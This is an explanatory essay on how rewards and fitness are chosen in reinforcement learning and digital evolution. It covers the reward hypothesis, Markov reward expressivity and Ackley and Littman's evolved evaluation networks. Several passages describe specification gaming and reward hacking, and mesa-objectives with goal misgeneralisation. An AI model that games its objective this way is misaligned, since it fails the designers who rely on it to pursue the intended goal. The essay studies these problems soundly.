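# What a learning algorithm should optimise: natural selection, fitness and reward in reinforcement learning

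## Background: rewards, fitness and the goals of a designer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. After each decision the program receives a number called the reward, and training changes the program so that it collects more reward over time. Evolutionary computation, a neighbouring field, borrows from biology. A computer keeps a population of candidate programs or simulated creatures, copies the successful ones with small random changes and discards the rest.

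Both methods need a measure of success, which in reinforcement learning a person usually writes down before training starts. Nobody writes one down in nature, where some organisms survive and reproduce and others do not. Over many generations this process has produced animals with hungers, fears and a capacity to learn. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have asked whether a learning program could also do without a written measure, and whether a person who does write one should simply write down what they want.

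### Learning from reward

The learner is called the agent, and what it acts on is its environment. A state is the situation at a given moment, an action is a move the agent can make in that state, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In the cycle that Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999) describe in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent perceives the state $s_t$ at time $t$ and selects an action $a_t$. The environment responds with a reward $r_t$, which may be zero, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$.

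The agent's task is to find a policy that collects a large total over time, even if that means passing up reward on the next step. This total is the return. Most formulations discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the agent never stops acting. It also determines how far ahead rewards matter when comparing policies, so choosing $\gamma$ is part of choosing the measure.

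A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state under a given policy. A small example from Moriarty and colleagues shows how value differs from reward. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid, moves only right or down, and collects the payoff in each box it enters. After one move down, the next box down pays 3 and the box to the right pays 1, so going down again gives the larger immediate reward. But from the 3, the agent can move only to a box worth 1 or one worth −5. It can therefore collect at most 10 over the rest of its path if it goes down, compared with 15 if it goes right.

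Such values are easy to work out on a small grid with known payoffs. Usually the agent has to estimate them from experience, and the most common way of doing so is temporal-difference learning, which compares predictions at consecutive moments. If the agent predicts a return of 5 in one state, receives nothing, and then predicts 2 in the next, the 5 was probably too high. The update is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

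where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting, the 5 becomes 3.5. Over many repetitions a single reward at the end of a long chain of states works its way back to the beginning.

A change in predicted value can therefore serve as a learning signal even on a step that brings no reward. If the predicted value rises after an agent moves, the move was probably good, and the agent can learn from it straight away.

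### Selection with and without a written score

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) stresses that it does not matter whether these occur in cells or in computer memory. The genome is the description that offspring inherit. Mutation is random change to the genome during copying. Selection is whatever causes some genomes to leave more copies than others.

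The genetic algorithm is the best-known method of this kind. In its simplest form, described by Mitchell and Forrest (1993) in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, it generates a random population, calculates the fitness of each member, builds a new population from the fitter ones by selection, mutation and the recombination of parents, and then repeats the last two steps. The selection rule can be as simple as deleting the worse half of the population and copying the rest, or it can copy members in proportion to their fitness.

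Moriarty and colleagues apply a genetic algorithm to the same grid problem that temporal-difference learning addresses. They write a policy as a genome with one gene per box, each gene holding "right" or "down". With 25 boxes there are about 33.5 million possible genomes. The algorithm runs each policy in the population from the starting corner and adds up the payoffs to get the policy's fitness, so fitness and return are the same number. The temporal-difference learner adjusts its estimates after every move, whereas the simple genetic algorithm uses only the total, so a policy with a good total passes on its bad moves along with its good ones.

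Fitness in the grid is explicit because a designer wrote a formula for it, which the computer evaluates. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals mate. They give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. According to *Genesis* (2026), a paper on a platform for evolution without fitness functions, virtually every algorithm in evolutionary computation relies on such a score.

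Fitness can also be implicit, as when digital organisms compete for a scarce resource, such as artificial food or the processor time they need to copy themselves, and those that get enough of it reproduce. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that no one defines the fitness function in such an environment; it emerges from the survival and reproduction of replicators. Mitchell and Forrest call explicit fitness "exogenous" and implicit fitness "endogenous". Their example of endogenous fitness is a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures that learn during their lives can breed once they have stored enough energy. An observer can still count each creature's offspring and call the count its fitness, but the count doesn't affect which creatures breed.

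When fitness is implicit, a designer still decides how much energy a plant contains and how much energy it takes to produce an offspring, and different amounts would favour different creatures. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) reports a version of this objection, that even where organisms build their own offspring, the programmer has to design some aspects of reproduction in advance. The designer sets the rules of the world but doesn't decide the final ranking, and it may be hard to foresee how those rules will affect which creatures reproduce.

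### Four things that "objective" can mean

When people say that a system "optimises" something, they may mean the designer's goal, the selection criterion, the reward, or whatever the trained policy in fact pursues, and this ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion.

The designer's goal is what the person building the system wants from it, whether or not the code captures it. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The formula in the program might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects, and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula is a proxy for the designer's goal, and it doesn't penalise the robot for putting the mug down in the right place so hard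 that the mug cracks. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the literal objective is a reward, this is more commonly called reward hacking.

The selection criterion determines which candidates a process keeps or copies, and the reward is the number from which a single agent learns. In much of reinforcement learning, one formula seems to serve as both, since training favours policies with a high return. Even there, the designer usually selects among runs too, changing the reward when the resulting behaviour is unsatisfactory and finally keeping the run that looks best. The designer's judgement is the criterion for keeping a run, while the reward guides only the learning within it. Researchers call the learning within one run or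 lifetime the inner loop, and the slower process that changes what the agent learns from, or how it learns, the outer loop. In an animal species, natural selection is the outer loop. An animal uses taste to learn to avoid a bitter plant, and has no access to a count of its descendants.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised *to do* from what it optimises *for*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a human searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. A neural network trained as a policy may likewise be just a set of habits that scored well, or it may run a search of its own, comparing possible plans by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call that standard the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion used to train the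 network, and the behavioural objective is the goal an observer would infer from watching the system act.

Training need not make these agree. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical reward throughout training. The difference appears only when someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent then heads skilfully for the red objects, it shows goal misgeneralisation, because its competence has carried over to the new maze but its goal was never the one the designer intended.

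Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution to illustrate the point. To a first approximation, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness (reproductive success counted across relatives as well as direct descendants), yet people generally do not care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. They call this an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their caution is reasonable, since evolution differs from the training of a neural network in many ways. The analogy does at least show that a selection process can produce agents whose aims differ from the criterion used to select them.

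Their term "base objective" covers both the selection criterion and the reward, which works well as long as the same number serves as both. When evolution and learning run together, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation, the two can differ and need separate names.

### Two foragers

Suppose a simulated world contains plants and creatures that eat them. Forager A lives for 100 steps, eats 40 plants and has 1 offspring. Forager B lives for 60 steps, eats 30 plants and has 3 offspring. The table compares them on several measures. The discounted rows show each forager's total return from birth, assuming a reward of 1 per plant and an even pace of eating.

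| Measure | Forager A | Forager B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps lived | 100 | 60 | A |
| Plants eaten | 40 | 30 | A |
| Plants eaten per step | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 25.4 | 22.6 | A |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 4.0 | 5.0 | B |
| Offspring | 1 | 3 | B |

Forager A ranks first by lifespan and total food, and forager B ranks first by reproduction. In the middle rows, the ranking depends on the discount rate, so choosing food as the reward does not settle which forager is better. Heavy discounting favours the one that eats faster, and light discounting favours the one that lives longer.

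Natural selection in this world would favour B, as long as B's offspring survive to breed. If every descendant had as many offspring as its ancestor, A would have one great-grandchild and B would have 27. Someone who built the simulation to study long-lived creatures would prefer A, but B's descendants would make up more and more of the population.

Now suppose the foragers learn during their lives, with a reward of 1 for each plant. Learning pushes each of them towards eating more. This may help reproduction, because food supplies the energy for offspring, or it may hurt, if a forager uses the time it needed for breeding to get one more plant. Rewarding births would match the selection criterion more closely, but it would give the learner few rewards to learn from. B would receive three in its life, compared with one every other step for food. A would receive only one, and if that came near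 the end of its life, A would have no time left to use it. So, depending on the world and the learner, a forager that learns from food might well leave more offspring than one that learns from births, even though food is not the selection criterion.

Who, then, chooses the measure, and must the learner receive the same one?

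## Which goals a single reward can express

Both questions depend on the assumption that one number per step can represent a goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually make this assumption, which they call the reward hypothesis. It comes from Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, who claims that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as an attempt to maximise the expected value of a single total, the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number. The cumulative sum is the return, and "expected" means that where chance plays a part, the agent should maximise the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

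*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 DeepMind blog post by Abel, Precup and colleagues, credits the wording to Sutton in 2004 and to Michael Littman, who lectured on it in 2017. Littman, who also built the simulated world with Ackley, has written about how hard rewards are to choose. He and his colleagues remarked that nobody knows how heavily to penalise scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The 2021 paper behind the blog post, which Littman co-wrote, found tasks that no ordinary reward can express.

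Sutton's sentence is too vague to prove or disprove, because "goals", "well thought of" and even "cumulative sum" could each mean several things. Much of the work on it has gone into defining these terms.

### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a preference between outcomes. An outcome is a history, the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preference must also cover lotteries over histories. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preference does. The paper focuses on Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest observation and action.

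The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for economics. Completeness requires that for any $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. When both hold, the person is indifferent. Completeness allows indifference, which is a judgement, but excludes having no judgement at all. Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$, which excludes preferences that run in a circle.

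Independence is about mixing the same thing into both sides of a comparison. For any third lottery $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$$

Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Heads wins an apple with the first coin and a banana with the second, and tails wins chocolate with either. Independence requires them to choose the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

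Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some $p$ the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise is exactly as good as $B$. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

Whenever a preference meets these four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks all the lotteries in order of preference. A designer could then set the reward after each step to the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. But that reward may depend on the agent's entire history, so an agent or designer with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

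The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes the dependence on the past. Let $t$ be one step of experience and $t \cdot A$ the lottery $A$ with that step placed in front of it. Bowling and colleagues require that

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as" and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. In terms of utility this is easier to read:

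$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Putting a step with $\gamma(t) = 0.9$ in front of two futures worth 10 and 4 shrinks the gap between them from 6 to 5.4. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't change which is better.

Their theorem is that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give

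$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and history $h$, with a utility of zero for the empty history. This is the familiar return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. So the hypothesis holds for goals that meet the conditions and fails for the rest. Anyone who wants to reject it needs a reasonable goal that breaks one of the five, or a reason to doubt that goals are preferences between histories in the first place.

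The same result holds when a designer writes a reward for a separate agent. The conditions then apply to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes.

### A task with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who needs a reward that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they prove that there are examples and environments for which no Markov reward works.

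One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Picture Bob walking back and forth between a left room and a right room, pressing button 1 or button 2 on each visit. Alice wants a different button in each room and doesn't mind which goes where. Suppose pressing button $i$ on the left pays $x_i$ and pressing button $j$ on the right pays $y_j$. If Bob starts on the left, the return is

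$$V_{ij} = \frac{x_i + \gamma y_j}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Alice accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. But whatever the four payments are,

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

because each side contains every payment once. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. So no choice of payments works.

The correct button on the right depends on which one Bob pressed on the left, but a reward that depends only on the present room and button can't account for that earlier press. The task breaks Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition because a different past reverses the ranking of two futures. In the blog post's more natural example, a robot should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise, so whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

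If Bob's state includes the last button he pressed, Alice can fix this by giving him a reward of 1 whenever his next press is different. The limitation therefore depends partly on what the designer counts as the state.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. For each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is evidence that such tasks are not just contrived corner cases, but it doesn't measure how often they come up in practice, because designers don't pick their tasks at random.

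Which goals a reward can express depends largely on how strictly one defines "express". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is a single policy, with a fixed action for each state, some reward will always make it optimal. They also want the reward to rank suboptimal policies correctly, because in a complex environment training rarely finds the optimal policy and the designer usually ends up with one of the others.

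A reward may also have to work in more than one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be *able* to return to its starting point, which a designer might well want. In a building, the designer can list the places with no way back and penalise each one, but this requires knowing the building's plan. Reinforcement learning is often used because nobody knows the environment in advance.

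### Getting food within a risk budget

A single reward can't express some goals even when the state includes memory. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose foraging gives 10 units of food and 0.2 units of risk, and hiding gives neither. The animal should get as much food as it can while keeping its expected risk at or below 0.1.

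If it forages with probability $p$, it gets $10p$ units of food on average and runs a risk of $0.2p$. Keeping the risk within the limit of 0.1 requires $p \le 0.5$. Food increases with $p$, so the best policy is to forage exactly half the time, which gives 5 units of food on average.

The usual way to try to get this behaviour from a single reward is to subtract a penalty for each unit of risk. The last three columns show each policy's expected reward at three sizes of penalty.

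| Policy | Food | Risk | Within limit? | Penalty 40 | Penalty 50 | Penalty 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forage a quarter of the time | 2.5 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Forage half the time | 5 | 0.10 | Yes | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Forage three quarters of the time | 7.5 | 0.15 | No | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Always forage | 10 | 0.20 | No | 2 | 0 | −2 |

With a penalty of 40, the agent does best by always foraging, at twice the permitted risk. With a penalty of 60, it does best by hiding and getting no food. With a penalty of 50, every policy scores zero, so the reward does not favour the one the designer wants.

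No cleverer choice of numbers will help. If foraging pays $F$ and hiding pays $H$, the expected reward is

$$pF + (1-p)H = H + p\,(F - H)$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Its highest point is at $p = 1$ if $F$ is larger and at $p = 0$ if $H$ is larger. If the two are equal the line is flat. A reward can therefore make the half-and-half policy optimal only by making every other policy optimal as well.

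The same obstacle appears in larger problems. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, mention the standard result that every Markov decision process (the usual model of an environment with a Markov reward) has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when a goal is built from several rewards, a single reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another does not amount to such a sum, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

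The independence condition fails. The animal should prefer hiding to foraging, because constant foraging exceeds the limit. But if each option is mixed half and half with hiding, the preference reverses. Hiding mixed with hiding still yields no food, while foraging mixed with hiding yields 5 units within the limit. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in an example with four possible histories. Continuity also fails. Hiding ranks below the half-and-half policy and above constant foraging, but no mixture of those two policies is exactly as good as hiding, because any mixture that includes some constant foraging exceeds the limit.

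One can defend independence here by objecting to the goal. On the days when the animal forages, it runs a risk of 0.2, and the fact that it might have hidden instead does not protect it. On this view, someone who minds risk should decide how much food a unit of risk is worth and keep that value fixed. But a designer may have been given only a limit on risk and have to guess the value, and the table shows that a small error around 50 moves the agent from one extreme to the other.

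If the decision comes up every day, the designer can partly get round this by adding the date to the state, then rewarding foraging on odd days and penalising it on even ones. This produces the right averages, but only because the designer has already worked out that the animal should forage on half the days. If the risk of foraging dropped to 0.1, the original goal would allow it every day, but the animal would still stay in on even days because of the penalty.

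Some algorithms keep food and risk as separate numbers during training, so the difficulty is with using a single reward rather than with learning. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some list of Markov rewards picks out that set. In the two rooms, Alice could count the presses of each button separately and accept only a Bob who does well on both counts. However, Bowling and colleagues note that any goal that needs a list must break at least one of the five conditions.

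Aversion to risk is a milder case. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it, though many people would not. One way to model this caution is to make each extra unit of return count for less. They prove that, with a discount rate of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can do this for every possible trajectory. Keeping a running total would fix the problem, because the designer could wait until the end and give a reward that rises more slowly as the total grows. Other kinds of caution break independence, which extra memory doesn't restore. *Three Dogmas* refers to the Allais paradox, in which people's choice between two gambles flips when the experimenter mixes the same outcome into both.

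### Do living things break the conditions?

Hamidi and Deacon think evolution supplies counterexamples. They argue that an animal's drives are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise, because temperature, acidity and similar variables are lethal outside certain bounds. They accept that several drives can be combined into one score, but they use the risk budget to argue that limits are hard to combine this way.

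The foraging example supports Hamidi and Deacon if the limit applies to an average. But lethal bounds apply to what happens to each animal. An animal dies when its own temperature goes too high, and a reward can register that event by giving 1 for every step the animal is alive and nothing afterwards. An agent that maximises this return will try to stay inside all its lethal bounds at once, and will take small risks when they lengthen its expected life. This behaviour is consistent with independence. To make their case, Hamidi and Deacon would need to show that animals keep their expected risk under a fixed limit instead of trading danger against food. Observing that an animal forages half the time wouldn't be enough, because an animal that remembers its last meal may alternate to maximise a single reward. Selection can also favour mixed behaviour when a whole lineage faces the same good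 and bad years.

Hamidi and Deacon also object to completeness. Evolution has produced organisms that persist in different ways in different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than a grasshopper. They conclude that the ultimate goal of living things, to survive and replicate, does not provide a complete ranking and so cannot be expressed as a scalar reward.

I don't think that follows — completeness applies to the preferences behind one goal.

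The lack of a ranking between species is compatible with a complete ranking within every individual. Grass and grasshoppers are separate organisms, and neither ever has to choose between living as one or the other. Similarly, two people can each have complete preferences about what to eat without there being any ranking of one person's dinners against the other's.

A goal of merely being good enough also gives a complete ranking. If an organism needs only to be viable, then every viable outcome ranks above every non-viable one, and outcomes within each group tie. A reward of 1 for viable outcomes and 0 for the rest represents this ranking.

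One has to look for incomplete preferences within a single agent, where they are hard to tell apart from indifference. One test is to improve one of the options slightly. Someone who is indifferent between a walk on the beach and a good breakfast should take the walk if it comes with a small bonus. If they still can't say which is better, the two were not equal, and completeness fails. *Three Dogmas* uses this pair, along with happiness and justice, to illustrate values that may have no common measure. These pairs are better candidates than species are, because one person can care about both values in a pair. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't reject the reward hypothesis on these grounds, but they advise researchers to know what they give up when they write a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

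Hamidi and Deacon extend their argument from species to individuals by drawing on theories in which patterns of activity compete and replicate inside one brain, much as organisms do in an ecosystem. If the competing patterns had no common ranking, one animal might have incomplete preferences. They also cite findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of an outcome rather than all carrying one signal. But a brain can learn from many signals and still arrive at a complete ranking of its options, so these findings don't settle whether an animal's preferences are complete.

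Their argument is stronger when applied to designers. Someone who wants a varied collection of organisms can't score each one on its own merits alone, because the value of one more grasshopper depends on what the collection already contains. Novelty search, for example, selects candidates for being unlike earlier ones.

### "Reward is enough" is a different claim

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They warn readers not to confuse this with the similar-sounding reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that rewards can express. Their thesis is about the abilities that appear when an agent maximises any one suitable reward. A goal with a risk budget is a problem for the reward hypothesis but not for their thesis, since an agent may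 become intelligent in pursuit of some other goal.

Their argument starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They observe that even a simple goal can require many abilities in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Perception, planning, memory and social skill all serve the same reward. The choice of reward may therefore matter little to whether intelligence emerges. They imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects, and suggest it might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and founding a company.

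The argument so far concerns what a successful maximiser would do. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice acquire these abilities. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded either. They concede that such games are far narrower than the natural world and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

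Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that reward maximisation can't explain many of the activities Silver and colleagues list, including knowledge, language and imitation. He traces the idea to the economists' picture of people as pure maximisers of gain, and says it overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through its consequences rather than through inner states. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with behaviourism and answered that a reinforcement learning agent may build and use its own internal states.

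Stephen Hanson, who has a background in animal behaviour, pressed Sutton on similar points in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Children learning to talk often ignore a parent's correction, so it is hard to identify the reward that teaches them grammar. Hanson also thought the paper should have explained how agents form internal models of the world. Sutton replied that the paper is about the problem, not the methods for solving it. An agent needs a model to get reward, so in his view reward is enough to lead it to build one.

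That reply defends the hypothesis but makes it less informative. Sutton says in the same conversation that a general ability to maximise reward makes an agent intelligent "almost by definition". If so, the substantial claim is the conjecture that trial and error will produce such an agent, and Hanson's question about language is directly relevant to that conjecture. The conjecture is also hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough or an agent that wasn't powerful enough.

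Silver and colleagues treat evolution as maximising one possible reward signal, reproductive success, which may explain the brain a baby is born with. Learning from an internal reward that serves fitness may then explain how that brain develops into an adult's. They note that an agent's internal reward can differ from the design goal it serves, but they don't explain how to find a good internal reward. If intelligence does emerge under almost any reward, designers have even more reason to choose the reward carefully, because an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would use its knowledge of tides, its helpers and its company to collect pebbles.

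## Learning from birth and death alone: Ackley and Littman's algorithm

About thirty years before *Reward is enough*, David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulation in which evolution had to find the internal reward. They worked at Bellcore, the research company of the regional American telephone firms. In *Michael Littman*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Littman recalls that he left college wanting to write programs that learn how to behave, and had more or less tried to invent reinforcement learning. Ackley told him it already existed, gave him Sutton's paper on temporal differences and got Sutton to give a talk.

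Sutton's methods learn from a given reward. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) removed the reward and asked "if learning could occur given only natural selection as feedback".

Ackley told the writer Kevin Kelly, for the book *Out of Control*, that he ranked teachers by how much information they give the learner. A strong teacher tells the learner the right answer. A weaker one doesn't know the answer but recognises it when the learner guesses it, and can perhaps hint that a guess is close. Ackley wanted the least informative teacher possible, and he thought that was death.

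A creature's death provides far less information than feedback on each of its actions. To estimate the difference roughly, suppose a creature chooses among four directions at each of 1,000 steps. A teacher who always named the best direction would supply up to 2 bits of information per step, or 2,000 in all. One who only called each move good or bad would supply up to 1,000. The creature dies only once, and even the exact time of its death carries at most about 10 bits. Because the dead creature can't use this information, only the population can "learn" from the death, in the sense that genomes whose carriers die early leave fewer copies.

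While the creature is alive, though, its senses supply plenty of information. *Learning and evolution*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that this information indicates only very indirectly how well the creature is doing or how it should change. Evolution might be able to turn the information into a reinforcement signal that the creature generates for itself. Ackley and Littman designed their algorithm, evolutionary reinforcement learning, to do this.

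### A world without a score

The creatures live on a grid with plants, carnivores, trees and walls. Each has levels of energy and health, and can move one square in any of four directions. A creature eats a plant by moving onto it, and may be eaten if it meets a carnivore.

The original paper gives few of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) had to choose many of the numbers when they rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid is 100 by 100 squares. A creature sees up to 4 squares in each direction and a carnivore up to 6. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, and eating a plant refills the store. A collision with a wall or an attack by a carnivore removes a tenth of full health. Carnivores cannot see a creature in a tree, but it has to climb down before it can go anywhere.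 A creature dies when its energy or health reaches zero.

In this version a creature needs 60 units of energy to reproduce and uses 50 of them doing so. If it breeds as soon as it can, it has 10 units left, enough for 33 moves, compared with 333 for a creature with a full store. Breeding early copies the genome sooner but may starve the parent. No formula determines whether breeding early or waiting is better, and the answer depends on how far away the next plant is.

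Creatures usually reproduce by cloning, with some random mutation. Mitchell and Forrest explain that two creatures near each other can also produce offspring by crossover, which combines parts of both genomes.

Kelly reports that Ackley tried to improve on the creatures that evolved. Ackley noticed resources they weren't using and edited their genomes so that they would. Individually, the edited creatures did better than any before them, but their populations stayed smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations. Kelly calls this testable proof that what is best for an individual isn't always best for its species. One anecdote is weak evidence for that claim, especially since the edited creatures never died out. Still, one plausible mechanism is that a creature that exploits a resource more thoroughly leaves less for the others, which a designer who judges creatures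 one at a time could easily miss.

### Two networks in one creature

Each creature has two small neural networks. A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and turns the sums into outputs. The action network takes what the creature senses and outputs a direction to move in. The evaluation network takes the same information and outputs a single number rating how good the creature's present situation is. The layout of the networks is the same in every creature, so only the weights differ from one creature to another.

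The genome contains the weights of the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network. Throughout life, learning changes the action weights but not the evaluation weights. Mitchell and Forrest describe the evaluation network as a set of innate goals, such as "being near food is good".

Writing $E_t$ for the evaluation at time $t$, each step of a creature's life goes as follows:

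1. The evaluation network computes $E_t$ from what the creature now senses.
2. The creature compares this with the previous evaluation by computing $r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$.
3. If $r_t$ is positive, the learning rule makes the last action more likely in the situation where the creature took it. If $r_t$ is negative, the rule makes it less likely.
4. The updated action network chooses the next move.

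The difference in the second step looks like the correction in temporal-difference learning, with the reward set to zero and no discounting. But these creatures' evaluation is fixed, so the difference affects only how they act.

The rule also gives credit only to the most recent action. Suppose a plant lies behind a wall and a creature has to step away from the plant to get round the wall. If the evaluation depends only on the distance to food, stepping away lowers it and the rule penalises the move, even though it leads to food. A learner that estimated its return could discover the detour from a reward at the end. This creature can learn it only if its evaluation network already rates the corner of the wall above the square facing the plant. The inherited evaluation must therefore act as a value function rather than a reward, reflecting what usually follows from a situation.

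When a creature breeds, its offspring get the genome it was born with, apart from any mutation or crossover. A parent may have spent hundreds of steps learning to walk towards plants, but its offspring start from the parent's initial action weights and have to learn this for themselves, usually guided by much the same evaluation.

### Turning a verdict into a target

The third step uses complementary reinforcement back-propagation, a method from Ackley and Littman's earlier paper, *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning*. Ordinary back-propagation compares each of a network's outputs with a target, the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward or punishment, so the method has to construct the target. After a reward, the target is the output the network just produced. After a punishment, it is the complement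 of that output, with every 1 changed to 0 and every 0 to 1.

Suppose the action network has two outputs, 0.6 and 0.3, each giving the probability of producing a 1 rather than a 0. The resulting pair of bits codes for one of four directions. This time the network produces 1 and 0, which had a probability of $0.6 \times 0.7$, or 42%. Suppose this pair means "east", and there is a plant in that direction. The creature moves east, and its evaluation rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

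Because the evaluation rose, the targets are 1 and 0. For an output $s$ with target $t$, the error is

$$e = (t - s)\,s\,(1 - s)$$

which comes to 0.096 for the first output and −0.063 for the second. The rule then changes each weight by the error times the strength of its input times a learning rate. With a learning rate of 1 and two inputs switched fully on, the outputs move to about 0.65 and 0.27, and the probability of going east in that situation rises from 42% to 47%. (This leaves out a refinement that stretches the outputs, so that the network can become certain of a move before they reach 0 or 1.)

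The rule uses only the sign of the difference, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 would have had the same effect. Evolution therefore only has to produce an evaluation that ranks situations usefully, even if the numerical values are wrong.

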